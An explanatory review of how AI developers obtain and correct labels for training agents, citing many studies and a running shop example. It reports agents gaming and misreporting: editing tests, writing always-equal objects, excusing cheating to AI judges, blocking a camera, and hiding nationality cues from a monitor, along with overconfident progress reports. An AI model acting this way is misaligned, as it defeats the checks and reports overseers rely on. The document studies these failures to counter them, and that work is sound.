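A strong "student" model trained on labels from a weak "teacher" can become more accurate than those labels, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in 2023. They took the gap in accuracy between the teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels, and measured how much of it the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

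Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, and it reached nearly GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. To get this result, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. Mallen and Belrose tried a version of that term on their smaller models and found it did not help. When Burns and colleagues trained models to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, a task much closer to judging an agent's work, the students recovered only about 10% of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels.

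The student improves on its teacher when the teacher's errors look like noise and the correct answer is the simpler pattern to learn. If the grader consistently misses one kind of error, the student can learn a different simple pattern, which is to produce whatever the grader accepts. If none of the test suites the shop uses check what happens when a sale ends, a capable student could learn that expired prices are fine.

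Another way to save labels is to buy them only for easy tasks and hope that the training generalizes to hard ones. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy questions usually gained 70–100% as much on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Labels for easy tasks also cost less and contain fewer mistakes, so they can be a better purchase than labels for hard tasks.

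Good behaviour may transfer from easy tasks to hard ones less well than knowledge does. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, put text games such as Wordle inside a simulated file system with planted shortcuts, for instance a hidden file containing the solution. Software recorded whenever an agent used one. When they tested five recent models on the same games at five difficulty levels, most cheated more as the games got harder. An agent that behaves well on easy tasks may therefore have had little reason to cheat, and labels from those tasks would contain few examples of the behaviour the developer wants to correct.

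### Correcting cheap labels with strong ones

A developer who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds can use an AI judge on every episode and estimate the judge's bias from a small sample. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Let $\tilde s$ be the judge's verdict and $s$ the strong label, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. With $N$ episodes that only the judge has scored and $n$ that have both verdicts, the estimated success rate is

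$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 episodes. Engineers review 200 other episodes chosen at random and pass 130 of them, while the judge passes those 130 and another 30. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 15 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 65%. The engineers' 200 verdicts alone also give 65%, but with a margin of error of 6.6 points. Combining them with the judge's verdicts, weighted optimally, reduces the margin to 4.9 points.

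The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the strong labels. Even with unlimited cheap verdicts, each strong label can be worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without the judge. In the example this factor is about 1.9, so the judge saves the owners nearly half of the reviews they would otherwise need. It would save much less if it also rejected good work.

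Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this factor cannot exceed 2 when the judge is no better than the model it judges. The proof assumes that all verdicts are pass or fail, that the developer picks the episodes for strong labelling at random, and that the estimate is right on average. Let $b$ be the model's true success rate and $A$ the share of episodes on which the judge agrees with the strong label. If

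$$0.5 \le A \le b$$

then $\rho^2$ is at most one half. A judge in this position makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so the judge's errors hide too much of the pattern in the model's failures. If the judge can give probabilities instead of plain verdicts, the limit still holds for prediction-powered inference under a similar condition. It rises to $2/\varepsilon$ if the judge makes only $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model. A judge with half the model's error rate could therefore save up to three-quarters of the labels.

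Actual savings were usually smaller. On a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot comparison, Dorner and colleagues found savings factors below 2 in nearly every case, including several where the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the main exception was a leading model judging the far weaker Llama-2 7B. They also showed that a high agreement rate does not remove the need for correction, because a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can still put a model's success rate 15 points too high or too low, and the error can differ from model to model.

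The condition does not hold for every agent. If the shop's agent succeeds on 30% of its jobs and the judge agrees with the engineers 80% of the time, the limit does not apply and larger savings are possible. The limit does apply when the developer is counting rare failures. If 98% of the caches that pass the grader are sound, a judge that approved all of them would agree with the engineers on 98%, and the developer's judge would have to exceed that rate to avoid the limit.

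A newer method, from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require the estimate to be right on average. It estimates the model's failure rate together with how many failures the judge catches and how often the judge raises a false alarm, using the strong labels to restrict each of the judge's rates to a plausible range. If the judge caught eight of ten known failures, for example, the method would assume that it catches between roughly 60% and 88% of all failures. A wrong range introduces a small bias, but the restriction prevents a few unusual labels from distorting the result.

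The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. A version that treated the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when strong labels were scarcest, so the method suits a team that can afford only a few dozen.

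### Training on faulty labels

Averages can be corrected afterwards, but a model in training learns from each wrong score as it arrives. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors only slow learning or change where it ends up. Their theory covers the common training method that compares several attempts at the same task. If $w$ is the share of attempts that are wrong, then in the simplest case it changes at the rate

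$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma(w)$ measures how much scores vary between attempts, and $J$ is again 1 minus the false pass rate and the false fail rate. Everything except $J$ is positive, so wrong answers disappear if $J$ is positive, but if it is negative, the grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones and the model unlearns the task.

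The team tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
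| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The claim that noise affects only the speed of training is less certain, because training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the models with $J = 0.3$ had made less than half of the full gain. The collapse of another model at $J = 0.4$, mentioned earlier, also doesn't fit that claim. Where the theory holds, a developer can compensate for random errors by training longer instead of getting better labels. At $J = 0.5$, training should take about twice as many steps.

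In the two rows with $J = 0.3$, false passes also seem to do more harm than false fails. By the formula, this is true only while the model gets most answers wrong. Once it gets more than half right, false fails slow it down more. The developer of an agent that is still bad at open-ended work should therefore worry more about false passes.

The formula also suggests which training tasks should get strong labels. With a perfect grader, progress is fastest on tasks that the model gets right half the time. On tasks it gets right 10% or 90% of the time, each step makes about a fifth as much progress.

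Systematic errors can do more harm, but the effect depends on the kind of error. In the arithmetic experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, false fails mostly delayed improvement, even when the grader rejected every answer in English. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other confused the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. False passes did more harm. When the grader accepted answers that were close to correct, the models stopped improving because nearly every attempt soon earned full marks. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the final results were worse.

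This experiment also mixed weak and strong labels in reinforcement learning, using the flawed grader for most training steps and a perfect one for the rest. Models that had stalled kept improving and mostly recovered when the perfect grader was used on every tenth step. Models that had collapsed because of the flaw needed it on every second step. For a run of 500 steps with 256 attempts each, using the perfect grader on every tenth step takes 12,800 labels, and using it on every second step takes 64,000. At *OSReward*'s price of $37 a label, that would be about $470,000 or $2.4 million.

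Even then, the models usually kept the habit that the flawed grader rewarded and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both graders. This is harmless in arithmetic, but a coding agent might similarly learn to write a sound cache and also preload the twelve pages in the speed test. The earlier SWE-Gym comparison gives a weaker reason to fix the grader.

### What it costs to find one failure

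To correct training or study reward hacking, a developer needs actual episodes on which the grader and the intended outcome differ. Let $a$ be the share of such episodes, $g$ the cost of running an episode and $s$ the cost of a strong label. If the developer labels everything, each case costs

$$\frac{g+s}{a}$$

With $a$ = 2%, $g$ = $5 and $s$ = $100, the developer pays $5,250 to run and label 50 episodes for each case found.

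A cheap screen, such as an AI judge that reads each episode for signs of cheating, can reduce the number of strong labels. Suppose it costs $k$ per episode and catches a share $r$ of the cases, and a share $p$ of its flags are right. The cost becomes

$$\frac{g+k}{a\,r}+\frac{s}{p}$$

With $k$ = $1, $r$ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.4, the developer screens 100 episodes per case for $600 and sends an average of 2.5 flagged episodes to an engineer for $250. Each case costs $850, less than a sixth of the price without a screen. If the episodes already exist from training, $g$ is zero and each case costs $350.

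The screen's false alarms can easily cost more than its misses. In this example, it wrongly flags about 1.5% of sound episodes. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them, only 17% of its flags would be right, and the price would rise to about $1,190. If it caught 65% of the cases instead of 50% and $p$ stayed the same, the price would fall only to about $710.

Measured values of $r$ vary a lot. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), two Claude models read the records of agents that had certainly cheated on programming tasks. The judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on tasks involving several files. In one missed case, the task was to stop using an outdated database setting, but an incorrect test still required it. The agent preferred the outdated setting and said this kept the code compatible with older versions. The judge accepted the explanation,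 although it contradicted the task.

Screening more episodes will catch more of the cheating that the screen can detect, but none of the kind it misses. In the example, the missed cases are half the total, and they are probably more troubling because they passed both the grader and the screen. Training only on flagged cases could even teach an agent to excuse its cheating more convincingly.

A developer can find the cases that flagging missed by labeling some unflagged episodes at random. About 1% of these episodes are cases, so each case found this way costs around $9,750, even if the episodes have already been run. A developer won't find many at that price, but random labels are also useful for estimating how many cases were missed. If 300 of them, costing $30,000, turn up no cases, then probably less than 1% of unflagged episodes are cases.

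Finding cases and measuring their frequency therefore require labelling different episodes. To find cases cheaply, the developer labels only flagged episodes. The screen helps little with measurement. If episodes are labelled at random, its correlation with the strong labels makes each strong label worth at most 1.23 labels used without the screen. The developer can do somewhat better by labelling a larger share of flagged episodes than of unflagged ones and weighting the results to correct for this. Even then, the best split puts only about 11% of the labels on flagged episodes and the rest on unflagged ones, which contain half of the cases.

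### Episodes with a known answer

A developer can avoid the search by building episodes in which the right verdict is known before the agent starts. Zhong and colleagues did this by making tests contradict the instructions. They gave the tests of existing programming tasks to a language model, which either changed one expected result or added a second test that required a different result for the same input. A solution that follows the instructions fails these tests, so any solution that passes has broken the instructions.

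For the tasks based on GitHub projects, the team checked that both the original fix and an empty change failed the altered tests. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed result and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests, leaving 349 of each kind. The team had no standard solutions to check against for another 103 short problems.

Leading models from 2025 cheated often. GPT-5 passed 54% of the GitHub tasks with contradictory tests and 76% of those with one changed result, although its instructions were to stop and report flawed tests. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote an object that evaluated as equal to any text, or counted how often the test called a function to return a different answer the second time.

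Small changes to the setting had large effects. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt and 1% under the strictest. On the GitHub tasks, giving it a way to end the task and ask for human help reduced cheating from 54% to 9%.

Such labels cost little. If one of the shop's engineers spends an hour writing a test that requires last month's price, and the agent attempts the job 100 times, the label adds $1.20 to the $5 cost of each episode, compared with $850 for a naturally occurring case. The developer must also reverse the score, because the false test would otherwise reward cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used this effect deliberately to turn 103 such problems into an environment for training models to hack.

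Labels from contradictory tests are cheap, but two tests that demand different results from the same function are easy to notice, and a model could learn that such a contradiction means it is being tested. It might then report contradictory tests every time and still exploit incomplete ones. ImpossibleBench measures cheating and was not designed to show whether models recognise its tasks or what they would learn from training on them.

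Other evidence on transfer is mixed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that allowed cheating. Two of the versions still hacked on ImpossibleBench tasks that they had not seen in training, even though they had first received character training, which teaches a model particular rules or values. Hacking evidently carries over between coding environments, so good behavior might too.

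Training on one kind of shortcut seems less likely to carry over to a different kind. Roth and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of trials where it could, but opened the solution file in only 10%. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file, but exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of trials. Each figure rests on a few dozen trials at most, and the software counted any reading of a hidden file as cheating, even if the agent was just looking around, but the differences are large. A developer who trains on one kind of planted shortcut should test the result on another.

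The two benchmarks also show opposite effects of difficulty. Roth and colleagues saw more cheating on harder games, while Zhong and colleagues saw more on tasks whose original versions were easy. This is probably because the tasks Zhong and colleagues used are impossible to solve honestly, so difficulty adds no motive to cheat and only makes it harder to cheat successfully.

Developers can also look for loopholes before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from Xiaomi, describes an agent whose only job is to break into the training tasks and pass them without doing the work. It found many loopholes that the developers had not seen during training. They closed these and reran the agent until it found no more. They also turned known cases of cheating into training examples. Closing loopholes could save many strong labels, because each fix protects every later episode. But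 the agent looks for leaked solutions and software weaknesses, so it would probably not notice that the shop's tests don't cover sales.

### A small, carefully overseen portion of training

If strong labels can't cover all of training, a developer might use them on a small part of it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests this as an addition to inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the grader. A model that then cheats is following instructions, so training should be less likely to turn it into one that cheats against its developers' wishes. Redwood proposes adding a smaller amount of training without that permission, on tasks where the developers trust their oversight, so that they don't have to rely entirely on the model behaving well once the permission is gone.

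A small number of strong labels might be enough for a reward-seeker, because it already has the skills and seeks a high score, so it mainly has to learn what now earns one. Redwood Research expects such a model to need few examples, and perhaps none if it trusts the developers' description of the new scoring. Training it this way would make its work more useful without changing its motives. Redwood describes the analysis as speculative and reports no experiment.

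*Countdown-Code* (2026) supports the part about inoculation. The researchers trained two small models on arithmetic puzzles with a prompt that pointed them to a loophole, and the models exploited it almost every time. When the researchers removed the prompt, the cheating nearly disappeared. The result doesn't show what an overseen portion would add, since these models behaved well without one.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* offers the closest evidence on what portion of episodes needs strong labels, though it is mixed. Occasional perfect grading rescued some of the training but left most of the bad habits in place. Those models also couldn't tell which grader would score them, whereas in Redwood's scheme a model can tell which tasks are overseen because they don't come with permission to cheat. This is partly intended, because the model won't have that permission in real use either. But if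 developers oversee only short tasks with clear answers, a reward-seeker could learn to be honest on those and keep cheating on week-long jobs.

*Shallow Beliefs* tested a related method for preventing emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of misconduct starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. The paper trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and then taught the model to hack. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompts work differently, since they give permission at the moment the model acts, but the result suggests that developers shouldn't assume a model will interpret its training as they intend.

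Inoculation teaches a model that it can do whatever training rewards while keeping its other motives intact. Redwood itself raises the more serious worry that a model with dangerous long-term aims could use the same idea to protect those aims.

The scheme would be cheap to try. Overseeing 1% of 100,000 episodes at $100 a label would cost $100,000. To learn whether the scheme works, the developer would need overseen tasks that resemble the rest of training, and a second set of strong labels for the tasks without oversight that is not used in training.

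## How the cost grows with the length of the task

At $150 an hour, $100 per label pays for 40 minutes of an experienced engineer's time. That may be enough to check an hour's work on the shop, but not a week's work on its cache or a rebuild that would take one person three months. If developers train agents on jobs of all three sizes, the price of a label depends mostly on how fast review time grows with the length of the job.

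### Three jobs for the shop

The one-hour job is to make the cache discard a price when a sale ends. The one-week job (40 hours) is to replace the cache, and the one-quarter job (500 hours) is to rebuild the whole shop. These are the times a skilled person would need, and an agent may be much faster.

Suppose a review takes a quarter as long as the job, close to the 27% that experts needed in *GDPval*. A label then costs about $38 for the fix, $1,500 for the cache and $18,750 for the rebuild. The table shows what 1,000 labels would cost from each source, under three more assumptions. Looking up a real-world outcome costs $5 whatever the job. Writing tests takes a fifth as long as the job, and the same tests are used for 100 attempts. An AI assistant cuts the reviewer's time to a fifth, roughly as in the earlier example with five alleged faults.

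| Source of 1,000 labels | One-hour fix | 40-hour cache | 500-hour rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world outcomes | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Tests | $300 | $12,000 | $150,000 |
| AI-assisted review | $7,500 | $300,000 | $3.75 million |
| Expert review | $37,500 | $1.5 million | $18.75 million |

These labels differ in quality. Tests might settle only 50–70% of what the owners want, and outcomes depend partly on luck. A proof would add the cost of writing a specification and of the computing needed to find the proof. For expert review of the rebuild, the shop would also run out of staff time before it ran out of money, because its ten engineers can spare a total of 2,000 hours a year, which is enough to label 16 rebuilds.

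The weakest assumption is the time review takes as a share of the job's length. At 10%, 1,000 labels for the rebuild cost $7.5 million, and at 50% they cost $37.5 million. In the *Remote Labor Index*, three evaluators together needed only about 2% of the freelancers' time. At that rate the rebuild labels cost $1.5 million, as much as the cache labels do at 25%, and a large developer could afford expert review. But most of the work they evaluated was easy to reject, and a good rebuild would need much closer review.

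The share may also change with the length of the job. If a job of $T$ hours takes $0.25\,T^{\beta}$ hours to review, the price of a label is

$$\$37.50 \times T^{\beta}$$

The table assumes $\beta = 1$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, because a reviewer can check a sample of a long job instead of all of it, the rebuild costs about $840 a label. If $\beta$ is 1.2, because the parts of a long job interact, the rebuild costs about $65,000 a label, and reviewing the job takes nearly as long as doing it.

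*GDPval* and the *Remote Labor Index* don't show which value is right, because each reports an average for a different kind of work and a different standard of review. To find out, someone would have to time the same reviewers on jobs of several lengths from the same projects. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI judges missed more of the cheating on tasks with several files than on short problems, which hints that their accuracy may fall as tasks get longer. But these are two different kinds of task, so the comparison doesn't show how accuracy changes with hours of work.

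### Four rounds of learning a year

Task length and outcome delay are separate quantities. A one-hour change to the way the shop records refunds might cause trouble only when the accountants close the year, while a 500-hour rebuild might crash on its first morning. The delay sets how often a developer can act on an outcome, check the result and act again. If the agent works for $w$ days, the outcome takes $d$ days and the update takes $u$ days, then

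$$\text{rounds per year} = \frac{365}{w+d+u}$$

With a 90-day delay this is about four, even if the agent and the update take almost no time.

Running the agent in a thousand shops at once gives the developer a thousand labels per quarter instead of one, which solves the shortage of labels and exposes rarer faults. But all the labels describe the same version of the model, so the developer still gets only one round of correction per quarter. Suppose 20% of the model's caches have a serious fault and each round halves that share. After a year the share is 1.25%, whether the developer watched a thousand shops or a hundred thousand. If outcomes arrived overnight, as in FutureWorld, the same four rounds would take less than a week.

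A larger batch might let the developer correct more faults at once, but it can't reveal faults that appear only in response to a correction. Cursor's model, for example, began asking needless questions after the company stopped it from issuing broken commands. If outcomes took 90 days to arrive, finding both habits would have taken about half a year. Releasing a new version every week doesn't help much either, because the developer would build each one without knowing how the previous dozen or so had turned out.

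Reinforcement learning usually involves hundreds of small updates. If each of 400 updates had to wait for new 90-day outcomes, the run would take about a century. Developers can make many updates from one batch, but with each update the data come from a more outdated version of the model. They therefore look for an earlier signal, such as a surrogate outcome or a chain of short forecasts.

### What else grows

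Longer tasks produce more output to read. In *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) report that their own solution to the first stage of one task is 42,000 lines of Java. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, an engineer would need 105 hours to read it.

There are also more places for an error to hide, which makes a clean review less convincing even if the reviewer is just as careful. Suppose serious flaws occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour of work, and the reviewer misses a share $m$ of them. If the reviewer finds nothing, the probability that the work has no serious flaw is

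$$e^{-\lambda m T}$$

If work contains one serious flaw per 100 hours on average and the reviewer misses 10% of flaws, the chance that work the reviewer passes has no serious flaw is 99.9% for the fix, 96% for the cache and 61% for the rebuild. Failures stay easy to label, since a rebuild with five flaws gives the reviewer five chances to find one. Successes are harder to confirm, and they are also rare, because fewer than 1% of rebuilds would have no serious flaw. Pass-or-fail labels would then give training almost nothing to compare, so the developer would need labels that distinguish degrees of quality.

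The owners can specify the one-hour fix in a sentence, but a request to rebuild the shop leaves hundreds of decisions open, such as what happens to half-filled baskets during the switch. The reviewer has to judge whether the agent chose reasonably, and competent reviewers will disagree about some of these choices. Part of the extra cost therefore goes into working out what the owners wanted.

Running the agent also costs more on longer tasks. If computing costs $5 for each hour of human work, one attempt costs $5 for the fix, $200 for the cache and $2,500 for the rebuild. A thousand attempts at the rebuild would cost $2.5 million, compared with $150,000 for the tests to grade them. Few developers would pay for even 100 attempts at the same rebuild, so sharing one set of tests among that many attempts saves less than it seems to.

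### Simulated outcomes

A simulator can run through a 90-day quarter in less than 90 days. In SMB Bench, the simulated wholesale business that Bansal and colleagues built, a model buys fruit and vegetables every morning of the quarter. It starts each day with a new conversation and its own notes, looks up records and supplier offers, and places orders. If it delivers too little to restaurants, they may order less in the following weeks. The simulator scores the whole quarter once, by how much value the business has gained.

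Over 859 runs, only three of 16 models did better on average than a fixed buying rule, which earned $6,412 a quarter. GPT-6 Astra came first with $7,749. A scripted buyer that followed wholesalers' usual practices earned $10,795, so even the best model could have earned much more.

The models often wrote down the right diagnosis and then didn't act on it. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters in which short deliveries could drive customers away. In 21% of them, the model noted that its own shortfalls had caused orders to drop. In under 4% of the quarters, it both noted this and protected all its customers within three days of the note. An expert who graded the notes would have rated many of these models too highly. To measure what missed actions were worth, the researchers replayed some episodes in the simulator with restocking orders that the model had planned but never placed. The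 quarter's result improved by 1.3–2.7% of sales.

They then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on the simulated outcomes. They restored quarters that other models had played to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and had Qwen finish each one four times. An attempt earned a reward if it made more profit than the original run. All the attempts faced the same random events, which can't be arranged in real shops, so luck mostly cancelled out. On a business kept out of training, the average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495 a quarter. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. The trained model did keep its commitments to customers more consistently.

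These labels are exact within the simulator, but their accuracy for real firms depends on the simulator's rules, such as the rule that customers cut their orders by two-thirds after three weeks of deliveries that are each a tenth short. The researchers fitted demand to public data and consulted wholesalers, but they did not test whether a model that earns more in the simulator also earns more in a real firm. Good decisions did not always carry over even from one simulated business to another. The trained model moved orders away from a failing supplier when a replacement could deliver in one day, but gave the failing supplier a larger share than before when replacements needed two days.

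The shop's owners could use a simulator to reject bad caches and to practise on rare events such as a supplier's collapse. To trust it for more than that, they would have to run several caches in real use for three months and see whether the simulator had ranked them correctly. Running more simulated quarters can't replace this comparison, because they all follow the simulator's rules.

### Checking each stage

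A developer can also split a long job into stages and label each one. *Multi-step SWE* does this for 69 programming tasks with 5 to 15 stages each. One task is to write an interpreter for the Lua programming language and then upgrade it through successive versions. The agent has two to four hours per stage and always continues from its own earlier code. A separate set of tests grades each stage.

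The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 57% of stages but finished only 18.5% of its attempts without failing a stage. Across all nine models, agents passed 70% of the stages that followed a pass and 14% of those that followed a failure. Some of this gap arises because weak models, and agents working on hard tasks, fail at every stage. Zeng and colleagues have not yet measured how much comes from building on faulty code, which would require starting agents from a correct solution to the earlier stages.

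Stage labels can save money if the developer stops at the first failure. Suppose the rebuild has ten equal stages and each passes 70% of the time when all earlier ones have passed. The expected number of stages to review is

$$\frac{1-0.7^{10}}{1-0.7} \approx 3.2$$

Stopping early cuts the cost of a label from $18,750 to about $6,100 and saves the developer about two-thirds of the computing. These savings shrink as agents improve, because better agents fail later or not at all. Stopping early would also wrongly fail an agent that would have repaired the fault itself.

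Agents' own progress reports cannot replace these checks. Stages that an agent called complete, without mentioning any shortcomings, still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all stages. Few failures came from lack of time. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, and an agent that misreads the instructions builds the same mistake into the tests it writes.

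Good stage tests took a lot of work to make. Every stage needed a reference solution, and experienced engineers reviewed every task twice. The team also attacked its own tests and found, for instance, that a background process could overwrite the file containing the score. For most stages the team could rely on an existing standard, such as the official Lua test suite or the recorded behaviour of the original program. The shop's owners would have such a standard for copying the old shop, but not for features that nobody has built.

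In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final verdict from the early part of an attempt. A strong model first compared finished attempts that had passed the tests with ones that had failed, and wrote a rubric for each task. During training, the agent stopped after 40 turns, and a judge scored its progress against the rubric. The judge might give credit for reproducing a bug before trying to fix it.

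A small model trained this way solved 51.6% of new tasks, compared with 49.7% after training on finished attempts and real test results. Its training used 53% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process). The two-point difference is too small to show that early scores are better, because the reported margins cover only variation in testing, not between training runs. But matching the usual method with about half the tokens would still be useful.

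The early scores were still weak labels for individual attempts. When two attempts had different final results, the judge ranked them correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores helped partly because they distinguished between attempts that got the same result on the final tests. Yao and colleagues' token count also leaves out the finished, tested attempts they used to build the rubrics. For a quarter-long job, a developer would have to pay for some complete rebuilds and their labels before early prediction could save anything.

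### Approving each step in advance

Instead of predicting the final score, an overseer can judge whether each step is a good idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, used this to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps to set up. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to prepare a trick now that pays off later. Their method rewards each action only with

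$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. With MONA, it scored lower in training but wrote better code, as measured by hidden tests.

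In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor, which looked for mentions of nationality, didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA received the same feedback on each step but did not learn to signal nationality. Its decisions were about as good as possible without using nationality.

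The researchers used a small grid world to vary the horizon, which is how far ahead rewards counted in training. The agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the game was supposed to end when a camera detected the box falling. As the horizon grew, the agent more often learned to block the camera and score twice. A very short horizon combined with poor foresight from the overseer could leave the agent unable to do the task at all.

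MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which MONA would probably have discouraged because it looked like a mistake to experts, though it turned out to be brilliant. The method also doesn't stop tricks that fit into a single step, such as code that hard-codes the answers the tests expect. The researchers therefore advise making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, and their experiments with language models had only two steps.

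Using real results to improve the overseer's estimates can undo the protection. When the researchers scored each loan summary by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision, the hidden signals returned because they led to better-scoring decisions. Asking a prediction market to estimate the result could have the same effect, since traders who spotted the signals would correctly bet on a high score.

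Step-by-step approval of the shop's rebuild would remove the 90-day wait but probably not reduce the hours of review, because an engineer has to understand the project to judge each step. It also can't supply knowledge the engineer lacks. MONA is therefore better at preventing an agent from learning elaborate tricks than at helping the owners determine whether the finished shop works.

### Evaluators that inspect the whole project

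In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team tried to automate the full review for long coding tasks. AI evaluators inspected complete programs that other models had written from a specification. Each evaluator turned the specification into a checklist, ran its own tests and gave an overall score. The team compared these scores with the results from the original projects' test suites on 104 tasks, with up to four attempts at each.

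Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the four evaluators, picked the attempt with the highest test score 70% of the time. Its rank correlation with the test results was 0.58, which means it put about 79% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. That is useful for choosing between attempts but too unreliable for a strong label, and the test suites it was compared against have gaps too.

Some of the evaluators' errors came from the size of the work. They read large parts of the code when they needed only a few files, which left less room for the relevant details. They also tested individual functions without checking that the whole program would start. Some repaired the code before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests. Better instructions raised one evaluator's success at picking the best attempt from 58% to 67%, but an even longer list of rules lowered it to 60%. The team did not break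 these results down by task length, so the results don't show how quickly an evaluator's accuracy falls as tasks get longer.

The team also used an evaluator to choose training data. A model trained on 9,139 attempts that the evaluator had approved scored 23.5 on a test of similar tasks, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of random attempts. Training on all 19,050 attempts, good and bad, gave 24.8, so using twice as much data helped more than filtering it. Filtering should become more useful relative to adding data as attempts become more expensive, because a developer who can afford only a few hundred rebuilds can't double the number.

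### Research as the hardest case

Research combines long tasks, slow outcomes and vague specifications. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, and a result may look sound for years before another group fails to reproduce it. Mathematics is the main exception, because a machine can check a proof as soon as it is written.

An expert's opinion of a hypothesis can cost far less than testing it. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers at the University of Chicago asked scientists to judge five AI-generated hypotheses based on their own work, which took about 15 minutes. At $150 an hour, that is $7.50 per hypothesis. But the scientists judged only whether each hypothesis seemed likely to be true, and testing one in a laboratory might take months. If each experiment costs $50,000, testing 1,000 hypotheses costs $50 million, compared with $7,500 for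 1,000 opinions.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an AI system that took two days to propose a hypothesis that a laboratory had needed most of a decade to work out. The laboratory could tell that the hypothesis was good because it had already done the work, but somebody still has to do the experiments to check a new one.

Scientists already notice this shift. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 of them and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, while the bottleneck moved towards experiments and checking. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.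 The survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Usage records are consistent with its findings. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise.

Computer science should be easier, because another researcher can rerun the experiments. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, mostly in AI itself. They found released code for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%, and a reported check that the ideas were new for only 38%. Nine systems were described as running the whole cycle of research and revising their work from the results. Only one had an externally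 validated check inside that cycle, and that system predates language-model agents. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and the people classifying the systems agreed less about novelty checks than about released files.

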